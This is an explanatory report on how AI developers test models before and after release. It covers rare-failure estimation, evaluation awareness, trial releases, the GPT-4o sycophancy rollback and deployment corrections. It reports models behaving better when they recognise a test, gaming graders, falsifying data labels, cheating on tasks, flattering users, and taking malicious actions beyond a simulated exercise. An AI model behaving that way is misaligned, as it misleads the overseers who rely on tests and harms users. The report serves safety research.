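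This is stratified sampling, which Williams and colleagues suggest as a future addition to deployment simulation. It improves the estimate only where the tester knows to look. In the example, the other half of the sample contains 500,000 ordinary conversations. Even if none of them fails, by the rule of three ordinary conversations could still account for about 6 failures per million, on top of the 10 from risky ones.

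Importance sampling applies the same idea to individual prompts or answers. The tester makes risky ones more likely than in ordinary use, then weights each failure by the probability of that prompt or answer in ordinary use divided by its probability in the test. If the test makes a prompt 1,000 times as likely, a failure on it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling with extrapolation from a model's internal calculations. They tested both methods on very small models, for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, and they checked the estimates against more than 4 billion random samples. Both methods did better than random testing, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling works only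 if it finds some of the inputs that cause the event.

Testing more of the prompts that are likely to fail greatly reduces the number of tests needed when failures are concentrated in a few kinds of prompt, but helps little when they are spread thinly across many. Kim and colleagues tested three models on school mathematics problems whose names and numbers could be changed. In one problem, about 82% of the wrong answers from the model gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Their method learned to favour such cases. At best, it needed 156 times fewer tests than random sampling for the same precision, but in most of their comparisons the reduction was less than fivefold.

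Other researchers keep the prompt fixed and look for rare answers to it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed why one answer per prompt is not enough. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only its most predictable answer to each. When they took 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

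Angell and colleagues estimated such probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than random testing. They altered the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. With 500 answers, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. If 500 ordinary answers had contained no failures, the rule of three could only have shown that the probability was below about 6 in 1,000. These estimates could serve as the elicitation probabilities that Jones and colleagues' method requires. But rewording a request, even without trying to trick the model, could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may not apply to another.

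The altered model may also fail in different ways from the original. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that reweighting can miss failures that the altered model rarely produces. The method therefore makes two estimates from the same answers. One reweights the failures, and the other extrapolates the trend in the failure rate back to the original model. A large gap between them suggests that at least one is wrong. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) generates answers with only the original model and devotes more computation to unfinished answers that seem likely to be informative.

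Most of these techniques need access to a model's weights or internal probabilities, which outside testers often lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only prompts and answers. It searches for severe failures in stages. If each stage keeps the most severe tenth of the cases and searches for new prompts near them, five stages reach behaviour that only one prompt in 100,000 would cause. The method found prompts that make models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. Some searches took as few as 200 tests.

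The probabilities in that study apply to artificial prompts, which the researchers built by converting random numbers into pieces of text. Testers can use these probabilities to compare models under the same conditions, but not to predict how often real users will see the problem. That would require knowing how likely people are to send each kind of prompt.

Deliberately causing failures can be dangerous, as Schwarzer and Niekum warn, especially if the model can act on real systems during the test. Reweighting past conversations cannot reveal rare risks that the old prompts do not bring out, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge.

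## Models that recognise a test

A test shows how a model will behave in use only if the model behaves the same way during the test. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users because it predicts that someone will grade it, or worse because it treats its actions as having no real consequences. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", whether or not the model mentions it.

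A larger sample does not correct the resulting error. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate *t* when it thinks it is in a test and at a rate *u* when it thinks the situation is real. It recognises a share *a* of tests as tests, and mistakes a share *b* of real situations for tests. Then

measured rate = *at* + (1 − *a*)*u*

rate in use = *bt* + (1 − *b*)*u*

and the second exceeds the first by (*a* − *b*)(*u* − *t*).

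For example, a model might misbehave in 2% of the situations it thinks are real and 0.1% of those it thinks are tests. If it never mistakes real use for a test, its true rate of misbehaviour in real use is 2%. If it recognises half the tests, the measured rate will be 1.05%, about half the true rate. If it recognises 96% of them, the measured rate will be 0.18%, about an eleventh of the true rate. Running more of the same tests would make the measurement more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 2%.

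The error is zero if the model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test (*u* = *t*), or if it suspects a test equally often in tests and in real use (*a* = *b*).

### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

A model may be able to tell a test from real use when asked. It may also write in its reasoning, without being asked, that it seems to be in a test. Neither proves that it behaves differently as a result.

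As part of their work on replaying past conversations, Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's recognition of tests and its unprompted mentions of them. For recognition, they gave a fresh copy of the model a complete transcript and asked whether it came from real use or a test. For mentions, they used a monitor to search the model's original reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its alignment. A second monitor looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. Metagaming is the broader category, since it includes reasoning about possible hidden checks on the model's code, even when that reasoning leaves open whether the model is in a test.

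| Source of the transcripts | Classed as a test when asked | Mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (public programming test) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| MonorepoBench (private programming test) | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |
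| AIME (public mathematics test) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private question set) | 98.9% | 0% | 0.8% |

GPT-5.2 recognised the private tests almost as reliably as the public ones, so it could recognise a test without having seen the questions before. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

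When asked, GPT-5.2 could identify nearly all the scheming tests, but it mentioned an alignment test unprompted in only about a quarter of the runs. In the others, it may have recognised the test without writing this down, or it may not have considered the possibility until asked. A low rate of mentions therefore does not show that a model mistook a test for real use.

OpenAI calls it oversight gaming when a model acts on its thoughts about grading or monitoring in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. To find such cases, a monitor reads the model's reasoning and judges whether those thoughts led to the behaviour. A model can mention a test and then do what it would have done anyway, and OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor's judgement does not establish cause.

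### How awareness grows during training

A model can come to mention alignment tests more often without being trained on them. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) examines a stage of o3's training in which OpenAI rewarded the model for solving difficult tasks. OpenAI did not train it on alignment tests during this stage and had not yet begun its safety training. The share of alignment-test runs in which the model mentioned being in such a test still rose from 2% to 20.6%.

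Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that training favours thinking about the grader because it helps a model earn rewards on many kinds of task. One of their tests supports the idea that incentives matter. When they told the model that a high score on some questions would stop OpenAI from deploying it, signs of evaluation awareness increased over training. They found no such increase when they said that a low score would stop deployment. Longer reasoning does not explain the trend, since in another test metagaming became more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

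Later alignment training did not reliably remove metagaming. In a test with an impossible programming task, it fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of runs. In a test that pushed the model to falsify a log, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the share of runs with misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

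### Apollo's test of GPT-6 Astra

Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for strategic deception and sabotage over three days, using six artificial environments. At the "xhigh" reasoning setting, the second-highest Apollo reported, 41.1% of Astra's samples contained a mention that it was being evaluated, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's. At "max", the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%.

In one environment that simulated research on AI model welfare, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. When told in the prompt how inaccurate data would harm AI models' welfare, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs.

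By the rule of three, 20,000 clean runs rule out a failure rate above about 0.015%, but only in situations that Astra does not distinguish from the test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because the model's awareness of being tested was high and the testing period was short. The 17 failures do show that the model sometimes falsifies data in a task of this kind.

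### The UK government's simulated test

AISI, by contrast, found a good deal of misbehaviour in its test, but could not tell whether Astra would behave the same way outside a simulation.

AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other models simulated the tools, so Astra could not reach any real system. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

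The fall from 12% to 0.4% is far too large to be chance. It suggests that most of the problem came from unclear instructions, which a developer or customer can often correct. However, an explicit ban also hints at what the testers are looking for, so part of the fall could come from Astra guessing the purpose of the test.

Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies. If it attacked outside targets only after correctly deciding that they were fake, the 60 runs would be much weaker evidence that it would attack real ones. But AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before exceeding their limits. A model that is careless in situations it thinks are unreal is still dangerous if it sometimes mistakes real ones for simulations.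 AISI was running further experiments to find out how much Astra's beliefs about whether its environment was real affected its actions.

### Newer models

By December 2026, test awareness had become more common in the latest models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz guesses from the trend that future Astra models will always be aware of tests unless OpenAI changes course. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering the possibility is weaker than concluding that it is true, but when a model nearly always raises it, testers have very few runs without it for comparison.

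According to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026), the research group Neo Research found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, like some American models, can tell when someone is evaluating them.

Rates from different rounds of testing are hard to compare. Forkast reported that, in an earlier round, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment tests in 16% of samples and a version of GPT-5.5 did so in 43%. When Apollo later tested Astra, it gave a rate of 27.7% for GPT-5.5. A lower rate can also be misleading if a model suspects a test without mentioning it. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Astra probably recognises tests more often than Sol but mentions them less, because it is more capable and reasons in fewer words. This is plausible, but it is inferred rather than measured.

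### Experiments that change what a model believes

To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, researchers have to vary that awareness while keeping the task the same. The simplest way is to tell the model it is being tested.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment that added one sentence to a task in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 could cheat. The sentence said that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, chose the change that seemed most likely to show an effect, and calls the results very tentative.

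The same post gives a reason to distrust Fable 5.2's low cheating rates elsewhere. The model cheated in only about 10% of runs across a set of planted traps, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming test whose exploitable flaws nobody had planted. peralice thinks Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, and is mainly better at avoiding traps.

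In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in long tasks where an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Its results did change substantially when it was told the purpose of the evaluation, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was incorrect.

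An agent might, for example, think that a test measures persistence when it measures respect for warnings, and so ignore a warning that it would obey in real use. The models with the largest gaps were also those that most often misidentified the test's purpose in their reasoning, which fits this explanation. The comparison with real use is less certain than the experiment, because situations that a researcher considers comparable may differ in difficulty.

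The two findings can be reconciled. The sentence added to Fable 5.2's task mentioned agents' behaviour, which hinted at the benchmark's purpose. That hint may be why the sentence worked, and a plain statement that the task was a test might have had less effect.

OpenAI hid an unauthorised shortcut in very hard security exercises to see whether models would use it. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol made a substantial attempt to use the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never tried. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the set-up is contrived and that Astra reasoned about grading in at least half of the runs. According to OpenAI, though, Astra mostly wondered whether the exercise was deliberately impossible. Sol also reasoned about how the trap worked and still tried the shortcut far more often than Astra, so recognising a test evidently does not always make a model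 behave well.

### Changing awareness inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for a pattern of internal activity that accompanies a concept, such as "this is a test", then weaken or strengthen that pattern while the model works. This lets them avoid giving the model any hint in words.

Anthropic weakened patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 connected with fake or suspicious content, which made the model mention evaluations less and misbehave more. Apollo's chief executive described this result in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025). According to the talk's summary, Hobbhahn reported more generally that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour.

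Weakening a pattern could disrupt the model, or remove a general wariness that also protects real users. Another Anthropic system card, quoted in the discussion thread *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, partly addresses this concern. Weakening one pattern that distinguished tests from conversations caused a moderate rise in misaligned behaviour. Random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects, so disruption alone is an unlikely explanation. Weakening the other patterns that Anthropic had linked to evaluation awareness also had much smaller effects, which suggests that the result depends heavily on which pattern researchers choose.

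These experiments give good evidence that a model's beliefs about a test can change its behaviour, but they do not support a standard correction. Awareness of being tested made the Claude models look safer than they were, while Hsu and Arnesen's models looked less safe in tests than in use. A developer that adjusted every test result by the same factor would therefore make some of its forecasts worse.

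### Remedies

One remedy is to make tests more realistic. Ivanov reports building a set of alignment tests, called LURE, that are indistinguishable from production data. Ivanov also argues that it would be acceptable for models to always suspect a test, provided they did so equally in real use (*a* = *b*). But a more capable successor may notice cues in a test that an earlier model could not recognise. Tests that require an unusual temptation are also harder to make realistic, because an easy chance to do something forbidden can look suspicious.

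Testers can replay real conversations instead of inventing situations. In the GPT-5.2 study, this reduced test recognition almost exactly to its level in real use. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model has to continue an older model's work, and an agent also has to use simulated tools. In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work.

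This does not necessarily mean that the replay was unconvincing, because several models had done the original work and some may have been less inclined to mention tests. OpenAI also found nearly identical rates of metagaming in production and in the replay. When it excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. That makes it less likely that openly stated suspicion produced the improvement, but it does not rule out an effect from suspicion that the models did not mention.

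Testers could look for such unspoken suspicion in a model's internal activity. They could train a probe, a small program that estimates from this activity whether the model thinks it is in a test. They could also weaken the pattern of activity linked to that belief and repeat the test. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that checking a probe also requires data from deployment. A probe that works on obvious tests might only have learned to recognise exam questions. Weakening the pattern means testing an altered model that nobody intends to release. Both methods require access to the model's internals.

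A developer could also try to train away a model's awareness of being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that penalising a model for thoughts about oversight, or for setting off a probe, may teach it to avoid detection while its behaviour still depends on those thoughts. They prefer to check new detection methods against models' written reasoning while models still express such thoughts openly.

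OpenAI has started to directly track the difference between agents' results in tests and in real use. This measures the tests' error without anyone having to know whether the model recognised that it was being tested. But the comparison requires records of real use, so the developer can learn how misleading its tests were only after people have started using the model.

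## Trial releases to a small share of users

A developer can collect evidence from real use before releasing a model to everyone. It can run the new model alongside the current one without showing users its responses, or let a small group use it first. Models are also less likely to recognise these trials as tests, because the users and their requests are real.

### Four ways to test on live traffic

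| Method | What goes in | What the developer measures | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Copies of users' messages; no user sees the new answers | Differences from the current model's answers, speed and cost | The developer has enough answers, or they are clearly worse |
| Small first release | Requests from a small share of users | Errors, delays, complaints and graders' flags | A measure passes a limit set in advance |
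| A/B test | Requests from users split at random between two versions | Ratings, preferences and how often people return | The planned end, or a clear loss for one version |
| Alpha group | Requests from volunteers who know the model is unfinished | Written comments and reports of faults | Volunteers report a serious problem |

In shadow running, the developer sends copies of users' messages to the candidate model as they arrive and stores its answers. Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* describes tools that use this method to look for differences between two versions of ordinary software. But two good answers from language models may share few words, so a grader has to judge them.

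Like deployment simulation, the method tests only one answer at a time, but it uses today's messages and also shows how fast the new model answers under real load. Agents again need simulated tools, because if both models could send email, a user's contacts would receive every email twice. Google's *Canarying Releases* warns that the two versions can also distort each other's measurements if they share stored data.

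Shadow running can find faults that earlier tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes an experiment with software upgrades for embodied agents, such as robots. Tests in an isolated environment found 60% of the faults, and shadow running found the other 40%. The split could be very different for a chatbot. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow running for high-risk medical uses, because staff can record a model's answers without acting on them, which avoids risk to patients.

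Engineers call a small first release a canary release, after the birds that miners took underground to detect poisonous gas. In an example from Google, a faulty new version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so 1% of all requests fail. The developer has to count each version's errors separately, since it might not notice such a small rise in the total. For changes to a model's instructions, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests starting with 5–10% of traffic, watching for 24 to 48 hours, and rolling back if test scores or user satisfaction fall.

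Google advises engineers to judge a trial release by at most about a dozen measures, starting with the clearest, such as crashes. This advice suits ordinary software better than language models, because a server reports an error when a request fails, while a model can return a flattering or false answer without any error or delay. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that research on canary releases mostly concerns software judged by engagement or system measures, and that few researchers have studied how well they work for models whose data keeps changing.

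Developers use a first release mainly to find faults, and an A/B test to find out which of two versions is better. Because the developer assigns users at random and runs both versions at the same time, any difference in the results comes from the versions or from chance. Comparing the week before a release with the week after is less reliable, since people may use the service differently for other reasons. Volunteers in an alpha group can explain what is wrong with a model, which the developer can't tell from a falling score. But people who volunteer to try unfinished software are unlikely to be typical users.

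### From GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, from the smallest version to the largest. It published a version with 124 million parameters in February, then versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam.

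OpenAI used the nine months to study the risk. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, and OpenAI said the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to publish the largest. OpenAI also watched online forums, where it found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that state-backed groups would have been much harder to observe.

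Because OpenAI published the weights at each stage, it could only have responded to problems by delaying or cancelling the next stage. Even that would have achieved less as time passed, because other groups were building their own copies of GPT-2. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. Stability AI had less time when it released the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. It planned to offer the model on its own computers before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

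A developer that keeps a model's weights private can widen access by adding users, and it chooses who gets access early. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose instead, partly because testers may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. The US government took on some of this role in June 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, reports that about 20 organisations received the model first. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the preview would test whether the safeguards let legitimate users do their normal work. The company opposed making such government involvement permanent, arguing that it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

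AI companies now often use early access to give defenders a head start. OpenAI first limited GPT-6 Astra to businesses so that they could fix security flaws, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Anthropic keeps two levels of access open indefinitely. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2, while Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with safeguards that limit it in risky areas. To separate the risks of new safeguards from those of a new model, Anthropic also planned to introduce safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model before relying on them for models like Mythos, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. None of these early groups resembles the general public, so a trial with them gives little idea of how a chatbot will affect, for example, a lonely teenager.

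### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most of them used. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

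The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial separately, including better use of memory and newer data. One of them added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) suggests that the new reward was too easy to increase. When training combines several rewards, a model tends to improve most on the easiest.

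OpenAI then ran offline tests on the update, using fixed sets of prompts, and the results were generally good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec included an instruction to avoid it. The small number of users who tried the new version in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who talk to each model before launch, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update.

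Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their *New York Times* article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that OpenAI had tried several candidate versions on users, and one called HH did best. People preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to continue conversations and praise the user.

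The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the newspaper that the team had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI released the update even though its staff had already identified the problem.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained, and one showed that the chatbot had said that a café selling soggy cereal had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving acceptably. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

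The rollback restored a version from late March, known internally as GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering. The rollback removed the worst version but left hundreds of millions of people with one that was still sycophantic, though less so.

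### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, and its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports results from such tests. In an offline test where lower scores are better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the faster of the two main GPT-5 models scored 0.052. OpenAI also measured sycophancy directly in a random sample of answers from early A/B tests. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

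This filled the main gap in the April test. But OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. If a similar grader produced the test results, part of the improvement could come from the model learning to score well on that grader.

The company had also said it would look for problems beyond sycophancy. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduces a test for emotional reliance and compares ChatGPT's default model from 15 August 2025 with an update launched on 3 October. Publishing these results also partly fulfilled another promise to explain smaller updates as well as major launches. By November 2025, users could choose between several personalities, as OpenAI had promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the failure.

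Other promises are hard to check from outside. OpenAI said it would block a launch over problems such as deception or personality, even if the A/B results looked good, and would take hands-on testing more seriously. GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment test before employees could use it, so at least one behavioural test can now block a model. This does not show what OpenAI would do if testers again disliked a model that users preferred. OpenAI also planned an opt-in alpha phase for some updates, but it is unclear whether it has run one.

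In its first account, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It has remained under commercial pressure to increase use. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer new model was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The goal gave staff a reason to favour versions that people come back to. It does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because more people may return to a product that has become more useful.

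### Why the A/B test failed

OpenAI wanted to know whether the update was better for users, but its A/B test mainly measured whether they liked it, and flattery increases approval. Suppose users approve of 70% of a model's honest answers and 80% of its flattering ones. If an update raises the share of flattering answers from 10% to 40%, overall approval rises from 71% to 74%, even if the answers are no better. Testing on more users would make the developer more certain that approval had risen, and so more confident in a bad decision to release the update.

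OpenAI also used thumbs-up ratings in both the training and the test, so a good test result was partly a sign that the training had worked as designed. Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person asks the question and judges the answer. In an A/B test of a chatbot, the same person nearly always does both.

The same trial could have revealed the fault if graders had checked a random sample of answers from each version for flattery, regardless of what users thought of them. If the share of flattering answers had risen from 5% to 10%, fewer than 500 answers from each version would usually have been enough to detect the increase.

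The reason so many people complained about a version that the test group had liked is less clear. After the full release, users could compare experiences and share the most absurd answers, which was harder to do in a small trial. The people who complained may also have been a minority. Lambert wonders whether the updated model was a better assistant for most tasks and failed only in personal reflection and debate. If so, the average result of the A/B test was accurate but did not show the conversations in which the model did harm. Separate results for conversations about personal problems might have revealed them.

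Repeated A/B tests could cause a similar problem more gradually. A developer that keeps only the versions people return to most will, over many updates, select for whatever brings people back, even if nobody trains the model to do that. Lambert wrote in May 2025 that the leading people who train models' behaviour did not have user retention "remotely on their radar". But they don't have to intend the effect, because managers make the selection when they choose which version to release.

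### Harms that small trials miss

Some harms take longer to appear than a trial lasts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some people had been absorbed in these conversations for weeks or months, far longer than a two-day first release. These cases alone do not show how often ChatGPT caused such crises.

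A developer could keep a small random group on the old version for several months and compare it with everyone else. This would give better evidence about effects that develop slowly than a short trial, but the developer would have to maintain the old version and withhold any improvements from that group. The result could also arrive too late to be useful. GPT-4o had five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in about a year, so a six-month comparison would usually cover more than one version.

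Users' ratings can be even more misleading when the harm falls on someone else. A swindler who gets a convincing message from a model will be satisfied with it, and the victim cannot rate it. Random assignment does not solve this problem. If people with the new version send more fraudulent messages, those messages will reach people in both groups, and a comparison of how much money each group lost might show no difference. Google describes a similar difficulty in ordinary software, where a faulty new version can also disrupt the old one. The developer could instead give each version to whole towns or companies, so that more of the effects stay within one group, or look for attempted fraud in the conversations.

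Even a large trial can miss rare harms if nobody measures them. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 34,000 users of each version, far more than an alpha group but well under 1% of ChatGPT's users. But in early 2025, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so a larger trial would not have detected such an increase.

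### Testing on people who do not know

People in an A/B test often do not know they are taking part. The main argument for such tests is that developers would otherwise usually give the same change to everyone at once. A trial on 1% of users exposes far fewer people to a fault, and random assignment gives the developer a better chance of noticing it. Telling people about the trial could change how they use the model and what they think of it. Developers also make so many small changes that users would probably stop reading requests for consent.

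These arguments are convincing for a change in page layout, but weaker for a change in how a chatbot answers someone who is suicidal or losing touch with reality. Such a person has more to lose than most users, may not notice that the model has changed, and cannot leave a trial they do not know about. The 981 people in the study of loneliness and chatbot use had at least agreed to take part in research. The company also benefits from a trial that increases use, which gives it a reason to overlook harm to a few participants.

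Consent matters for full releases as well as trials, because a full release can also be an experiment on people who do not know about it. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Releasing the update without the A/B test would have exposed more people to the fault, with less chance to learn from it.

Developers could reasonably run unannounced trials of changes they have no particular reason to fear, provided that users know such trials take place and can opt out. When staff suspect that a change will affect users' mental health, the developer should test it first by shadow running, then with adult volunteers who know what the concern is. Volunteers would represent ordinary users less accurately, and some may look for the fault because they have heard about it. Shadow running shows no one the new answers, but it still sends private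 conversations to an unreleased model, which people may also object to.

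## Rolling back a deployed model

A developer that discovers a fault after release can often correct it without taking the model away from everyone. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the options into five groups: restricting who uses the model, how often they use it, which features it has, or what they may use it for, and shutting it down. These options apply to models that people reach through a service the developer controls. The developer can't enforce most of them on copies that other people hold.

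### The range of corrections

The table lists corrections from mildest to strongest, with a return to an earlier model listed separately. O'Brien and colleagues treat that return mainly as a fallback for customers who lose access to the newest model. The times are rough and apply only if the developer has the necessary tools ready.

| Correction | What it can fix | Time needed | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
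| Change the instructions | Tone, length and other habits | Minutes to hours | The same weights, which may not follow the new instructions reliably |
| Add or tighten a filter | Content that software can recognise, such as malware | Hours to days | Dangerous answers the filter misses, and harmless ones it blocks |
| Limit some users or uses | Misuse by people the developer can identify | Minutes to hours | Faults that affect everyone, and offenders who open new accounts |
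| Switch off a feature | Harm that depends on a tool, such as web access | Minutes to hours | Bad answers that need no tool |
| Revert to an earlier model | Faults that came with the new model | Under an hour to several days | The earlier model's faults, and whatever the new one has already done |
| Shut down | All further failures on the developer's own service | Minutes to hours | Users without a service, and copies elsewhere |

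Even a change to a model's instructions needs testing. In April 2026, Anthropic told its programming assistant Claude Code to keep final responses to 100 words unless a task required more detail. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after introducing it.

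A filter can still work when a user has gotten the model to answer requests it would normally refuse. *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviews ways to control AI while people are using it, suggests that controls outside the model may be more resilient than those that depend on the model.

Developers can also limit a model by place or subject. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a classification of real responses to AI incidents, includes OpenAI's decision to block ChatGPT in Italy after an order from the country's data protection authority in 2023. In another case, after critics objected to how ChatGPT dealt with people in distress, OpenAI changed the chatbot's answers to questions about personal problems and added reminders to take breaks.

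These corrections work best in combination. For example, if someone used a model to design a dangerous pathogen, O'Brien and colleagues would have the developer keep the model running only for customers whose safety depends on it. Everyone else would go back to the previous generation until the developer had fixed the problem.

A shutdown can be temporary or permanent. The developer can stop offering the model, cut power to the computers that run it, destroy the weights, or promise not to release it again without an independent review. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it posted offensive messages, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that invented facts, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few other products depended on either model by then. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that many businesses have built into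 their own software.

### Planning for a correction

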